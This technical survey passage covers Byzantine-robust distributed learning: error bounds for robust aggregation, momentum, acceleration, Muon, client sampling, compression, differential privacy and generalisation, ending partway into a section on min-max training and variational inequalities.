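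The remaining gap mostly affects how many Byzantine workers can be tolerated. With this rule, κB² < 1 requires f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²). For B = 2, fewer than one worker in 11 can be Byzantine, while the breakdown point is one in six.

Because G can grow with the model's dimension, Gaucher and colleagues also extended the lemma to rules whose error depends only on the largest variance in any one direction. One such rule, the covariance-agnostic filter, reached lower final errors in their tests on MNIST, but its training runs were highly unstable.

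### Noisy gradients

Real workers compute gradients on small batches. In April 2026 Ruan and colleagues worked out what noise does to the bound under general (G, B) heterogeneity. The expected spread of the honest vectors is now at most σ² + G² + B²‖∇ℓ(x)‖², so the rule's expected squared error gains a term κσ², and the floor of robust SGD without momentum becomes of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

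Noise leaves a floor even though honest noise averages out over many rounds, because the rule's error depends on the spread and can point the same way every time. For example, suppose there are no Byzantine workers and all workers share the loss ½x², so their gradients are x plus noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the server's rule returns the average minus √κ times the standard deviation of the received values, which is the largest error the coefficient κ permits. With many workers, the output is about x − √κ · σ, so training settles near x = √κ · σ, where the squared gradient is κσ², or 0.1 for κ = 0.1 and σ = 1.

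Worker momentum with β = 0.99 divides the variance by 199, so the squared gradient in the toy case falls to about 0.0005. Ruan and colleagues let β approach 1 as the step size shrinks, so the part of the floor due to noise disappears.

Heterogeneity has the same effect in the toy case, except that momentum cannot shrink it. If exact honest gradients have spread G² + B²x², training stalls where the error is as large as the gradient, so x² = κG² + κB²x². This gives x² = κG²/(1 − κB²), the floor from the descent proof. Ruan and colleagues' lower bounds come from the same steady drift. For the heterogeneity part of the floor, the bounds hold for all the step sizes and momentum settings in their convergence theorems.

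These lower bounds concern the worst rule with a given κ. When two of 200 workers are Byzantine, Krum's proven κ is about 6, roughly 600 times the smallest possible value, but Krum does not necessarily perform 600 times worse on any actual problem.

The reduction also does not cover worker momentum. The lemma applies when the server receives gradients computed at the current model, but with momentum, workers send a running average that includes gradients from earlier models. Gaucher and colleagues note that their approach covers robust SGD but not worker momentum. Ruan and colleagues needed a separate analysis, which requires κB² to be below a constant smaller than 1.

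Their experiments separate the two causes of the floor. In a one-dimensional problem with only honest workers, they built a rule whose error is exactly κ times the spread. The final error grew with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² in which training worked. The theoretical limit is B² = 1/κ, which is 20, 10 and 5 for the three values of κ they tried.

They then trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 workers and four standard rules, again without an attack at first. With very uneven data and batches of 64 examples, momentum made almost no difference, and every rule stayed visibly behind plain averaging. When all workers had similar data and the batch size was one, robust SGD did much worse than averaging, but adding momentum nearly closed the gap. With uneven data, a batch size of one and four Byzantine workers, momentum helped under all three attacks tested, but a gap remained.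 The same happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

### Training in fewer rounds

Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, and each round sends the whole model and a whole gradient over the network. Gaucher and colleagues used the reduction to build two faster methods for strongly convex losses.

The simpler one is for a server with a stand-in loss p that it can evaluate by itself. This could be the loss on a small dataset of its own, or that of a worker it knows to be honest. In each round the server obtains a robust gradient v at xₜ and then moves to the x that minimises

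p(x) + ⟨v − ∇p(xₜ), x⟩ + (1/(2γ))‖x − xₜ‖².

The middle term corrects the slope of the stand-in so that it equals v at the current model. The last term keeps the step short. The server does more computation, but the number of rounds is now proportional to D/μ, where D is the largest difference in curvature between p and the honest average loss. If all data come from one source and the stand-in uses m examples, D is of order L/√m, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 examples, the number of rounds could fall by up to a factor of 100, while the floor stays of the same order. Obtaining a stand-in is difficult, however, because many servers hold no data and have no trusted worker.

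The other method uses acceleration, a family of techniques going back to Yurii Nesterov that combine the latest gradient with the direction of earlier steps. This reduces the number of rounds from the order of L/μ to √(L/μ). When L/μ is 10,000, that means about 100 rounds instead of 10,000, up to constants and logarithms. Gaucher and colleagues' version computes two robust gradients per iteration, one for a trial step and one for updating the model.

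The accelerated method reaches a floor of order κG²/μ, as plain gradient descent does, but it tolerates less relative error. Gradient descent works with any κB² below 1, while the accelerated method keeps its full speed only if κB² is below about 1/√(L/μ). The next table expresses such conditions as a share of Byzantine workers, with c = L/μ. It assumes the worst case, in which B² is about as large as c, and omits constants.

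| Method | Relative error allowed | Byzantine share allowed | Share for c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1/c | 1% |
| Accelerated, Gaucher and colleagues | 1/√c | 1/c^1.5 | 0.1% |
| Accelerated, two analyses from 2025 | 1/c | 1/c² | 0.01% |
| Accelerated, an analysis from 2023 | 1/c^1.5 | 1/c^2.5 | 0.001% |

The two 2025 analyses also assume no absolute error, so they cover Byzantine workers only when G = 0.

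Convergence slows gradually as the relative error rises above the threshold. The theorem allows a relative error of up to 1/16, and in this range the number of rounds grows like κB² · L/μ. For L/μ = 10,000 and a relative error of 0.05, this is on the order of 500 rounds, still far fewer than gradient descent needs.

Nobody knows whether accelerated methods must be more fragile than gradient descent. The threshold for relative error comes from a proof, and no lower bound shows that it is necessary. For absolute error, a 2013 result seemed to imply that acceleration must raise the error floor by a factor of √(L/μ), but in 2021 Jambulapati and colleagues found an accelerated method that avoids this. The threshold for relative error may be removable too. Acceleration for losses that are not strongly convex is also an open problem.

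In practice, acceleration helped when the data were similar across workers. Gaucher and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 honest workers, using the Huber-type rule against a version of the "a little is enough" attack tuned to do the most damage. The table shows the remaining error as a share of the initial error for mildly uneven data.

| Method | Rounds to reach 0.01%, no Byzantine workers | Rounds to reach the floor, 1 of 41 Byzantine | Floor, 1 in 5 Byzantine |
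|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2,414 | 339 | 88% |
| Stand-in loss | 31 | 10 | 89% |
| Acceleration | 367 | 171 | over 100% |
| Both | 151 | 59 | 89% |

With one Byzantine worker, all four methods stopped at the same floor of 1.6%. Gaucher and colleagues describe the counts as both iterations and communications. An accelerated iteration needs two aggregated gradients, so the true saving may be half as large.

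On more uneven data, the advantage of acceleration disappeared. With one Byzantine worker in 41, gradient descent reached its floor of 4.6% in 107 rounds, while the accelerated method took 123 rounds to reach 4.7%. With one in nine, gradient descent still improved slightly on the untrained model, but both accelerated versions ended up worse than it. The method with only a stand-in loss remained about as robust as gradient descent throughout. It is therefore probably the better choice for any server that has a stand-in loss.

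### Muon, a step that ignores the gradient's length

All of these methods measure errors by Euclidean distance. Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that has done well on large language models, does not fit this pattern. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and Muon sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient to 1 before taking a step. For example, a gradient with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere becomes the identity matrix, so the weak direction gets as large a step as the strong one. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations.

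*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) describes a method in which the server robustly aggregates the workers' momentum into a matrix m, then applies the Muon step to m. Part of the reduction still applies, since the adversary affects the step only through the error in m. But the descent argument has to change, because the length of the step no longer depends on the length of the gradient.

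Write N for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and let γ be the size of the step. With smoothness measured in the matching norms, one round gives

ℓ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ ℓ(xₜ) − γ · N(∇ℓ(xₜ)) + 2γ · N(m − ∇ℓ(xₜ)) + Lγ²/2.

The error counts twice, so even a tiny Muon step is certain to lower the loss only if the error is less than half as large as the gradient. With gradient descent, the error could be nearly as large as the gradient. An example shows that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose the true gradient is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with N = 2, and attackers shift its second diagonal entry from 1 to −0.01. The error is 1.01, just over half of N. Gradient descent still makes progress in the first direction and does negligible harm in the second. Muon enlarges the false −0.01 to −1, so to first order the harm in the second direction cancels the progress in the first.

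The assumptions about aggregation and data change too. Malinovsky and colleagues require the expected error of the rule, measured by N, to be at most a times the average distance between two honest matrices. They limit heterogeneity by assuming that the average distance between an honest gradient and the honest average is at most G + B · N(∇ℓ(x)). Both assumptions use distances where the Euclidean theory uses squared distances, which weakens the possible guarantees. In the Euclidean theory the best possible κ goes to zero as Byzantine workers become rare, but here no rule can guarantee a value of a below ½, even with one Byzantine worker among thousands.

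Suppose n − f workers send zero and f workers send some matrix Z. If the f workers are honest, they shift the honest average by about f/n times Z, and the average distance between honest matrices is about 2f/n times N(Z). Both sizes are proportional to f, so their ratio stays near ½. With squared distances, the error is proportional to f² and the spread to f, so the ratio vanishes as f/n goes to zero.

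The theorem for general smooth losses requires 4aB < 1, and heterogeneity leaves a floor of 4aG/(1 − 4aB). Malinovsky and colleagues prove that a geometric median computed with the nuclear norm satisfies their condition. With 20% Byzantine workers, this rule has a = 8/3, so B must be below about 0.09, and even with B = 0 the floor is more than ten times G. Computing this median may also take a great deal of computation.

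The bound depends on dimension through the noise. The noise variance σ² is measured in the Euclidean norm, and the nuclear norm of a matrix can exceed its Euclidean norm by a factor of √r, where r is the smaller side. The factor is about 23 for a 512 × 512 matrix and 192 for a network with 72 such matrices. It matters less than its size suggests, because the theorem also measures the gradient by its nuclear norm. The factor weakens the result most when the gradient is concentrated in a few directions and the noise is spread over all of them. Malinovsky and colleagues also prove a version for rules with the usual squared-distance guarantee. In this version, the heterogeneity floor can shrink as Byzantine workers become rarer, but √r multiplies G as well.

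### What Muon gains in practice

The experiments look much better than the theory. In the main experiment, 25 workers trained the image network ResNet-18 on very unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data for 500 rounds. Five of the workers were Byzantine in the attacked runs. The server averaged the workers' messages in random pairs and took a geometric median. The methods differed only in the final step. Normalised SGD gives the whole update a fixed length, and the sign method keeps only the sign of each entry. The directional attack shifts the honest mean by about 0.45 standard deviations in each coordinate, against the sign of the mean. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over the ten classes.

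| Step | No attack | Reversed mean | Reversed mean, scaled by 0.1 | Directional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.8% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| Normalised SGD | 49.0% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 30.4% |
| Sign | 54.3% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 74.0% |

Muon is far ahead in every column, including the one without an attack, so most of its advantage comes from faster training. The directional attack lowered average accuracy by 14 points for Muon, 15 for SGD and 13 for the sign method, which gives little reason to think that Muon resists attacks better. Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell much further, from 72% without an attack to 25% under the directional one.

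Malinovsky and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which Muon and a Euclidean step normalised layer by layer both continued from the same trained model for 200 rounds. Without an attack, they reached 91.4% and 90.8%. When the attackers sent the honest mean times −5, these figures fell to 85.0% and 82.4%. Muon lost 1.9 points less, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.3. Under a directional attack 30 times stronger than the one in the table, the difference was 0.8 points and could be due to chance. Muon may be more robust, but only slightly.

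The choice of attack mattered more. Under the milder attacks, Muon did as well or better with plain averaging than with the geometric median. When attackers sent the negative of the honest workers' mean, it reached 88.3% accuracy with averaging and 78.4% with the median. If a fifth of the workers send that message, the average is still 0.6 times the honest mean, and Muon's update does not depend on the gradient's length. A stronger attacker tried four candidate messages against the server's geometric median in each round and sent the most harmful one. Under this attack, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging, which is chance level for ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

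Under the directional attack, Muon did best with moderate momentum, reaching 82.7% at β = 0.7, compared with 73.4% with no momentum, 74.0% at β = 0.9 and 51.0% at β = 0.97. The theory allows β to approach 1 over a long run, but 500 rounds is evidently too short for that.

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on simple short stories, using seven honest workers and two that sent either harmless or malicious messages. They measured perplexity per byte, roughly the number of equally likely options left for the next byte, so lower is better. Muon scored 1.88 without an attack and 1.94 under the strong directional attack. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, scored 2.27 and 2.36, and SGD scored 5.04 and 7.03. The attack raised the underlying loss by about the same amount for Muon and AdamW, so here too Muon's lead came mainly from better training.

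## Client sampling, compression, privacy and performance on new data, 2021–2026

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the same n workers answer in every round. A server that trains across millions of phones instead contacts a small random sample each round, because it cannot wait for phones that lose their connection or run low on battery. Even if at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, their share of a sample can by chance be much higher than f/n.

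### A Byzantine majority by chance

Suppose the server draws five of 20 workers at random each round, and four of the 20 are Byzantine. Of the 15,504 possible samples, 480 contain three Byzantine workers and 16 contain all four, so the chance of a Byzantine majority is 3.2%. Over T rounds, the chance of at least one such sample is 1 − 0.968ᵀ, which is 28% after 10 rounds, 51% after 22 and 96% after 100. One such round can be enough to ruin the model. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees for rules such as Krum assume fixed limits on Byzantine workers in every round.

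Larger samples help a great deal. The next table assumes a very large population in which 20% of workers are Byzantine.

| Workers sampled | Byzantine majority in one round | At least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | almost certain |
| 25 | 0.04% | 31% |
| 100 | about 5 in a trillion | about 5 in a billion |

A server that samples hundreds of phones per round is fairly safe from drawing a Byzantine majority. But when honest workers hold different data, a Byzantine share well below half can be too large to tolerate.

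A 2021 method by Data and Diggavi avoids the problem by always sampling at least three times as many workers as can be Byzantine. In the example, that means sampling at least 12 of the 20 workers, which saves little communication.

### Limiting what one round can do

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, allow rounds in which every sampled worker is Byzantine. They build on Byz-VR-MARINA, the variance-reduction method in which workers usually send only the change in their gradient. Most rounds go like this:

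1. The server moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ and samples a few workers.
2. Each sampled worker computes, on a small batch, how much its gradient changed between the two models.
3. The server shortens any reported change that is longer than α‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ to that length.
4. It applies a robust rule to the changes and adds the result to its previous gradient estimate.

The threshold makes sense because the loss functions are smooth. If the smoothness constant L is 10 and the model moved by 0.01, no honest gradient can have changed by more than 0.1. Setting α = 10 therefore leaves honest messages unchanged, while a sample consisting only of attackers can shift the estimate by only about 0.1. As training settles, the steps shrink, and so does the largest possible shift. The method converges even if the server samples a single worker per round.

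As in Byz-VR-MARINA, the server occasionally requests exact gradients, here from a larger sample of workers. It does not clip these gradients, so the sample must be large enough to guarantee an honest majority. In the example with 20 workers, the sample needs at least nine workers.

The proof assumes that the server knows an upper bound below one half on the share of Byzantine workers, that the loss on each example is smooth, and that heterogeneity is bounded. It also requires an aggregation rule whose output is never much longer than its longest input, a condition that only unusual rules fail. If all workers take part, the guarantee is the same as for Byz-VR-MARINA. With client sampling, the analysis requires smaller step sizes. Malinovsky and colleagues also suggest adding clipping to other robust methods, but only as a heuristic.

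Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that exact gradients or large batches are inefficient in deep learning. In their method, DeMoA, the server keeps the latest momentum vector from every worker and applies the robust rule to all n of them, including those it did not sample. Byzantine workers then never exceed f out of n. If the server samples each worker with probability p, it updates worker i's stored vector by

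mᵢ ← (1 − ap)mᵢ + a · gᵢ if it sampled the worker, and mᵢ ← (1 − ap)mᵢ otherwise.

With p = 0.1 and a = 0.5, every stored vector shrinks by 5% per round, and a sampled worker adds half of its new gradient. If the gradient stays at g, the stored vector is g on average.

A simpler design would leave the vectors of unsampled workers unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues reject it as noisier, but their variance formula for it omits the correlation between its two terms. If the gradient stays at g, an unchanged copy of g is exactly right, while a copy that fades whenever its worker is unsampled fluctuates with the random sampling. The fading is therefore probably not why the method works.

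In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 20% of workers were Byzantine and the server sampled 10% per round, DeMoA had the best accuracy and the existing methods failed. The theory allows a step size at most proportional to p, the fraction of workers sampled, so sampling a tenth of the workers means steps at least ten times smaller than with all of them. Storage is also a problem, because the stored vectors for a million phones and a model with a million parameters take up four terabytes at four bytes per number.

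### Compressed messages

Workers can also save communication by sending only k of the d entries of their gradients, either the k largest or k random ones multiplied by d/k. The random version is correct on average, but honest workers with identical gradients can then send different vectors. Suppose every honest worker has the gradient (1, 1) and sends one random entry. About half send (2, 0) and the rest send (0, 2). The honest spread rises from 0 to 2, and an aggregation rule's error can grow with it.

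In general, sending k of a gradient's d entries, chosen at random, adds up to (d/k − 1) times the gradient's squared length to the spread. If workers send 1% of the entries, this has much the same effect as raising B² by 99, so the convergence condition κB² < 1 would require κ to be below about 0.01.

A better approach is to compress something that shrinks. In Byz-DM21, the method of *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, both the server and worker i keep a copy hᵢ of what the server knows about that worker. In each round the worker

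1. updates a running average vᵢ of its gradients,
2. updates a second running average uᵢ, this time of the vᵢ,
3. compresses the difference uᵢ − hᵢ and sends it.

The worker and the server both add the message to hᵢ, and the server applies a robust rule to the n copies. For example, suppose uᵢ stays at (3, 1), hᵢ starts at zero and the worker sends only the largest entry. The first message is (3, 0) and the second is (0, 1), after which hᵢ equals uᵢ. The second averaging step halves the noise variance when the averages are long, but it also doubles the average age of the gradients in them.

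Byz-DM21 takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reduce the gradient norm to ε, the same order as worker momentum without compression. The proof assumes smooth losses, bounded noise variance, f < n/2 and honest gradients whose spread is at most G² everywhere (so B = 0). The method doesn't need large batches or exact gradients. A variant with variance reduction takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds if the gradient of each example is also smooth. Both methods have an error floor of order κG², which matches the known lower bound if κ is of order f/n.

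With exact gradients, the number of rounds is of order L√(κ + 1) · d/(kε²), so sending a tenth of the entries can take ten times as many rounds. With noisy gradients, the leading term does not depend on k, so compression affects only terms that matter less as ε shrinks. However, ε cannot go below the floor, so when the data differ a lot across clients, training may stop before those terms become relatively small.

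The paper also says that, without Byzantine workers, the noise part of the error shrinks as more workers join. Its theorem does not show this, because the bound contains a term with (κ + 1)σ², which is still σ² when κ = 0.

In a test with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, both versions trained a simple classifier faster than the rival methods while sending 10% of the entries. Byz-VR-MARINA also trained quickly but fluctuated heavily under attack.

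### Privacy noise gives attackers room

Gradients can reveal the records they were computed from, even when the data stays on the workers. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ for every set S of outputs and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Here ε measures privacy instead of accuracy, and smaller values give stronger privacy.

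If workers do not trust the server, each one clips its message to a maximum length and adds random noise before sending it. Suppose honest gradients have length at most 1, the model has a million parameters, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Each noise vector is then about 100 long. Averaging over 1,000 honest workers would reduce the noise to about 3. But a robust rule's error depends on the honest spread, which is now about 10,000, so with κ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 32. An attacker can also send a vector 100 away from the honest average without standing out. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict between privacy and robustness.

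Most earlier proofs that combined privacy with robustness assumed that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which fails even for the loss ½x². Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, removed this assumption. Their workers clip the difference between a running average of their gradients and a stored copy, so the gradients themselves can be long. The server adds only a small fraction of each noisy message to its own copy, which keeps the noise from building up. The proof needs smooth losses and noise whose extreme values are very rare. With high probability, the average squared gradient norm over the run is at most of order

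Δ · (R + R^(2/3)), where R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √κ · √d/ε + √κ.

Here Δ depends on the initial loss, the sampling noise and the heterogeneity at the starting model. The first term of R comes from privacy, the last comes from Byzantine workers, and the middle one arises only when both apply.

The bound is of little use for large models. If R is above 1, the bound is no better than what smoothness already implies about the untrained model. Ignoring constants, R is below 1 only if there are more than d/ε² honest workers and κ is below ε²/d. With a million parameters and ε = 8, that means more than 15,625 honest workers and no more than about 64 Byzantine workers per million.

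Islamov and colleagues call the bound essentially tight because it resembles a lower bound for strongly convex losses, but that is not a matching lower bound for the non-convex losses they study. Without privacy noise, a separate theorem gives a floor of order κG², which does match. In tests on MNIST with 20 honest workers and ε between 3 and 23, the method performed at least as well as two competing methods.

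### Noise added by a trusted server

If everyone in a hospital network trusts the server, it can aggregate first and add noise once, so the noise does not widen the honest spread within a round. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies this case under user-level privacy, which is stronger because it hides a worker's whole dataset instead of a single record. D and D′ therefore differ in all the data of one honest worker.

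Their method, ByzULDP, uses the trimmed mean and momentum on both sides. Before aggregating, the server replaces each worker's momentum vector mᵢ by

β · (last noisy aggregate) + (1 − β) · mᵢ.

One worker can now change the result only 1 − β times as much, so the server can scale down its noise by the same factor. For the trimmed mean, this is equivalent to taking a running average of noisy aggregates, which reduces the privacy noise just as worker momentum reduces sampling noise. According to Xiang and colleagues, the privacy part of their error bound grows without limit if the server omits this step.

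For strongly convex losses, the expected squared distance to the best model, once training has run long enough, is at most of order

κG²/μ² + (L/μ) · (1 + f/n) · dC² log(1/δ)/(μ²ε²n²),

where C is the maximum length of a gradient. They also prove a lower bound for every method with this kind of privacy:

(f/n) · G²/μ² + (1 + f/n) · dG² log(1/δ)/(μ²ε²(n − f)²).

The trimmed mean has a κ of order f/n, so the bounds match up to the factor L/μ when C and G are of similar size. They do not yet match for non-convex losses, where the lower bound on the squared gradient has a privacy term of order d/(εn)², but the method guarantees only the square root of that term. With a million parameters, 10,000 workers and ε = 1, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, leaving out the other factors.

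The main gain is that combining privacy with robustness adds a smaller term to the bound. With 1,000 workers, 250 of them Byzantine, the added term is a quarter of the size of the term for privacy alone. In the bound for an earlier method, CAFCOR, it is 250 times the size. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CAFCOR does not need a trusted server. Xiang and colleagues also assume bounded gradients, and their theorem requires κB² to be at most 1/600, which allows very little variation in the scale of honest gradients.

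In experiments of this size on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), the trimmed mean was the most accurate rule under privacy noise. The geometric and coordinate-wise medians were too inaccurate to be useful. Replacing one worker's vector can move a median a long way no matter how many workers there are, so the server has to add more noise.

GISKARD adds noise after aggregation without a trusted server. The participants find the median of each coordinate by repeated secret counts. If values lie between −1 and 1, the participants first count how many values are at most 0. If the noisy count exceeds half the total, the median is probably at most 0, and they next count how many values are at most −0.5. A Byzantine participant can change each count by at most one. Small committees do the counting by secure computation, which reveals only the noisy totals. The protocol requires fewer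 than a quarter of participants to be Byzantine, and Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants.

### From training loss to new data

All these bounds concern the loss on the honest workers' training data. The error on new data also depends on the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new examples and the training loss. One way to bound this gap is to show that the model depends little on any single training example, so it cannot have memorised much. A training method is s-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most s. Its average generalisation gap is then at most s.

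Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, compared Byzantine workers with data poisoning. A poisoned worker follows the protocol but has false training data, chosen in advance. For smooth convex losses with gradients no longer than C, T rounds with step size γ and m examples per worker, the stability under Byzantine workers is at most

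2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)).

Here κ refers to the honest variance in the worst single direction. Without Byzantine workers, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term doesn't shrink with more data.

Boudou and colleagues got their sharpest results with an aggregation rule called SMEA. For each group of n − f vectors, SMEA computes the variance in the direction where it is largest, then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. The table shows the extra instability caused by misbehaving workers, omitting constants and the factor γC²T.

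| Share of misbehaving workers | Byzantine | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | at most √(f/(n − f)), no matching lower bound | f/(n − f), matched |
| From 1/3 to a fixed distance below 1/2 | √(f/(n − f)), matched | f/(n − f), matched |
| Close to 1/2 | at least √(f/(n − 2f)) | f/(n − f), matched |

The construction behind the Byzantine lower bound works with three workers, one of them Byzantine. The model has one parameter x, and the loss on an example z is zx, so the gradient is z. One honest worker's examples are all 1 and the other's are all −1. The Byzantine worker sends 2. SMEA keeps the two closest values, 1 and 2, and averages them to 1.5, so after T rounds x has moved to −1.5γT.

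If one of the first worker's examples changes from 1 to 0, that worker sends 1 − 1/m. The Byzantine worker responds by sending a huge number instead. SMEA discards it and averages the two honest values, so x barely moves. Changing one example among 2m therefore changes the final parameter by about 1.5γT.

A poisoned worker cannot send 2, because its gradients also have length at most C = 1, and it cannot react to what it sees. But if the honest workers send 0 and −1 and the poisoned one sends a value just below 1, a small change to the first honest worker's data makes SMEA select a different pair. This moves the final parameter by about γT, which is less than before but still substantial.

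Instability gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, so Boudou and colleagues also built data distributions on which the gap is exactly s/(4(n − f)). On these, the worst Byzantine attack produces a larger gap than any poisoning attack, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This factor is 2 when a third of workers misbehave and about 7 when 50 out of 101 do. The gap itself can still be small when there are many honest workers. In simulations with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks also did more harm than poisoning when fewer than a third of workers misbehaved, but it remains open whether the difference in that range is more than a constant factor.

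Optimisation theory does not capture this difference because it measures only how far the aggregated vector is from the honest gradient, and the worst-case distance is of the same order for both kinds of attack. Stability analysis compares two training runs on nearly identical data. Poisoned gradients come from the same fixed, smooth losses in both runs, whereas Byzantine messages can change completely from one run to the other.

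### More noise, then less harm

*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, published in July 2026, shows that a little privacy noise reduces stability when some workers are Byzantine, even though noise might be expected to improve stability by making the model depend less on any one example. Each honest worker adds noise to its own gradients, and the server again uses SMEA.

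In this attack, the Byzantine workers first watch the honest messages to infer whether a particular example is in the training data, then send false vectors that depend on the answer. More noise makes the inference less likely to succeed, but it also spreads the honest messages further apart, which makes a successful attack more harmful.

When privacy is weak, the attackers still have a reasonable chance of guessing correctly, so the extra harm dominates and instability grows in proportion to the noise. The upper and lower bounds match here, under technical conditions that include a model dimension proportional to the number of honest workers. When privacy is strong, the attackers are close to guessing at random and the damage cannot exceed the maximum loss, so instability eventually falls towards zero. Here the bounds agree only on how instability depends on ε.

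In experiments with seven workers, usually one of them Byzantine, the generalisation gap rose and then fell as noise increased, as predicted, for simple classifiers on artificial data and MNIST. A small image network on CIFAR-10, which the theory does not cover, behaved similarly. Strong noise is not a practical way to reduce the gap because it also raises the training loss, and even a model that has learned nothing has no gap. According to the paper, privacy settings used in practice usually lie in the weak regime, where more noise worsens both the training loss and the generalisation gap.

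## Min-max training and the loss of a common measure of progress, 2022–2023

Every guarantee so far concerns machines that minimise one loss together. Some models instead use min-max training, which adjusts one set of parameters to lower a loss and another set to raise it. No single loss has to fall as this training improves, so the descent proof that made results easy to carry over between minimisation methods no longer works.

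### One set of parameters against another

The best-known example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial images, and another, the discriminator, classifies images as real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to increase the discriminator's errors.

Adversarial training, which makes a classifier resistant to small changes in its inputs, has the same structure. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, train a network on m images a₁, …, aₘ with labels b₁, …, bₘ by solving

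min over u, max over v of (1/m) · Σ h(u; aᵢ + v, bᵢ) − (λ/2)‖v‖².

Here u holds the network's parameters, h is the classification loss, and v is a disturbance added to every image. The last term penalises large disturbances.

In general, one side chooses x to lower f(x, y) and the other chooses y to raise it. A solution is a saddle point (x*, y*), where neither side can improve by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

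The simplest interesting case is f(x, y) = xy, whose saddle point is (0, 0). The value of f is 0 there but also at (1000, 0), so a server cannot use it to measure training progress.

A variational inequality puts both sides' parameters into one vector z = (x, y) and both gradients into one vector field,

F(z) = (∇ₓf(x, y), −∇ᵧf(x, y)).

The minus sign lets both sides improve by stepping against F. Without constraints, the problem is to find z* with F(z*) = 0. If the parameters must stay in some set, the condition becomes ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in that set, hence the word "inequality". Minimisation is the special case F = ∇ℓ.

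The format also covers games in which the two sides have unrelated losses. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) explains that practitioners often give the generator its own loss, so the GAN is no longer a min-max problem for a single f. Stacking the gradients of the two losses still gives a field F.

With distributed data, each honest worker i has its own field Fᵢ, and the goal is to find a point where the average of these fields over the n − f honest workers is zero.

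### What replaces convexity

Proofs about fields need assumptions about where F points. Three are common:

- F is monotone if ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w. Two points that both step against F do not, to first order, move further apart.
- F is μ-quasi-strongly monotone if ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z*‖² for all z, with μ > 0. A step against F always has a part that points towards the solution, and this part is at least μ times the distance to it.
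- F is ℓ-star-cocoercive if ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ ‖F(z)‖²/ℓ for all z. The field may point sideways only where it is short.

Many proofs also assume that F is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖. When F is a gradient, this is the smoothness condition given earlier.

The field of xy is F(x, y) = (y, −x). It is perpendicular to z = (x, y), so ⟨F(z), z⟩ = 0 everywhere. The field is monotone but satisfies neither of the other two conditions.

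Adding some curvature changes this. The game f(x, y) = ½x² + 10xy − ½y² has the field F(z) = (x + 10y, y − 10x), for which ⟨F(z), z⟩ = ‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = 101‖z‖². Hence μ = 1, L ≈ 10.05 and ℓ = 101. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (Loizou, Berard and colleagues, 2021), strong monotonicity and the Lipschitz condition put ℓ between L and L²/μ, so this game has the largest ℓ possible for its μ and L. The gradient of a smooth convex loss always has ℓ = L, so the two constants differ only when the field rotates.

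Quasi-strong monotonicity and star-cocoercivity compare each point z only with the solution, so they can hold for fields that are not monotone. They may still be unrealistic for neural networks, because the losses of standard GANs are not convex, and Gidel and colleagues note that an equilibrium may not exist.

### Spiralling out and spiralling in

The direct counterpart of gradient descent is gradient descent-ascent, in which both sides step at once:

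z ← z − γF(z).

On the game xy this means x ← x − γy and y ← y + γx. The new squared distance from the solution is

(x − γy)² + (y + γx)² = (1 + γ²)(x² + y²),

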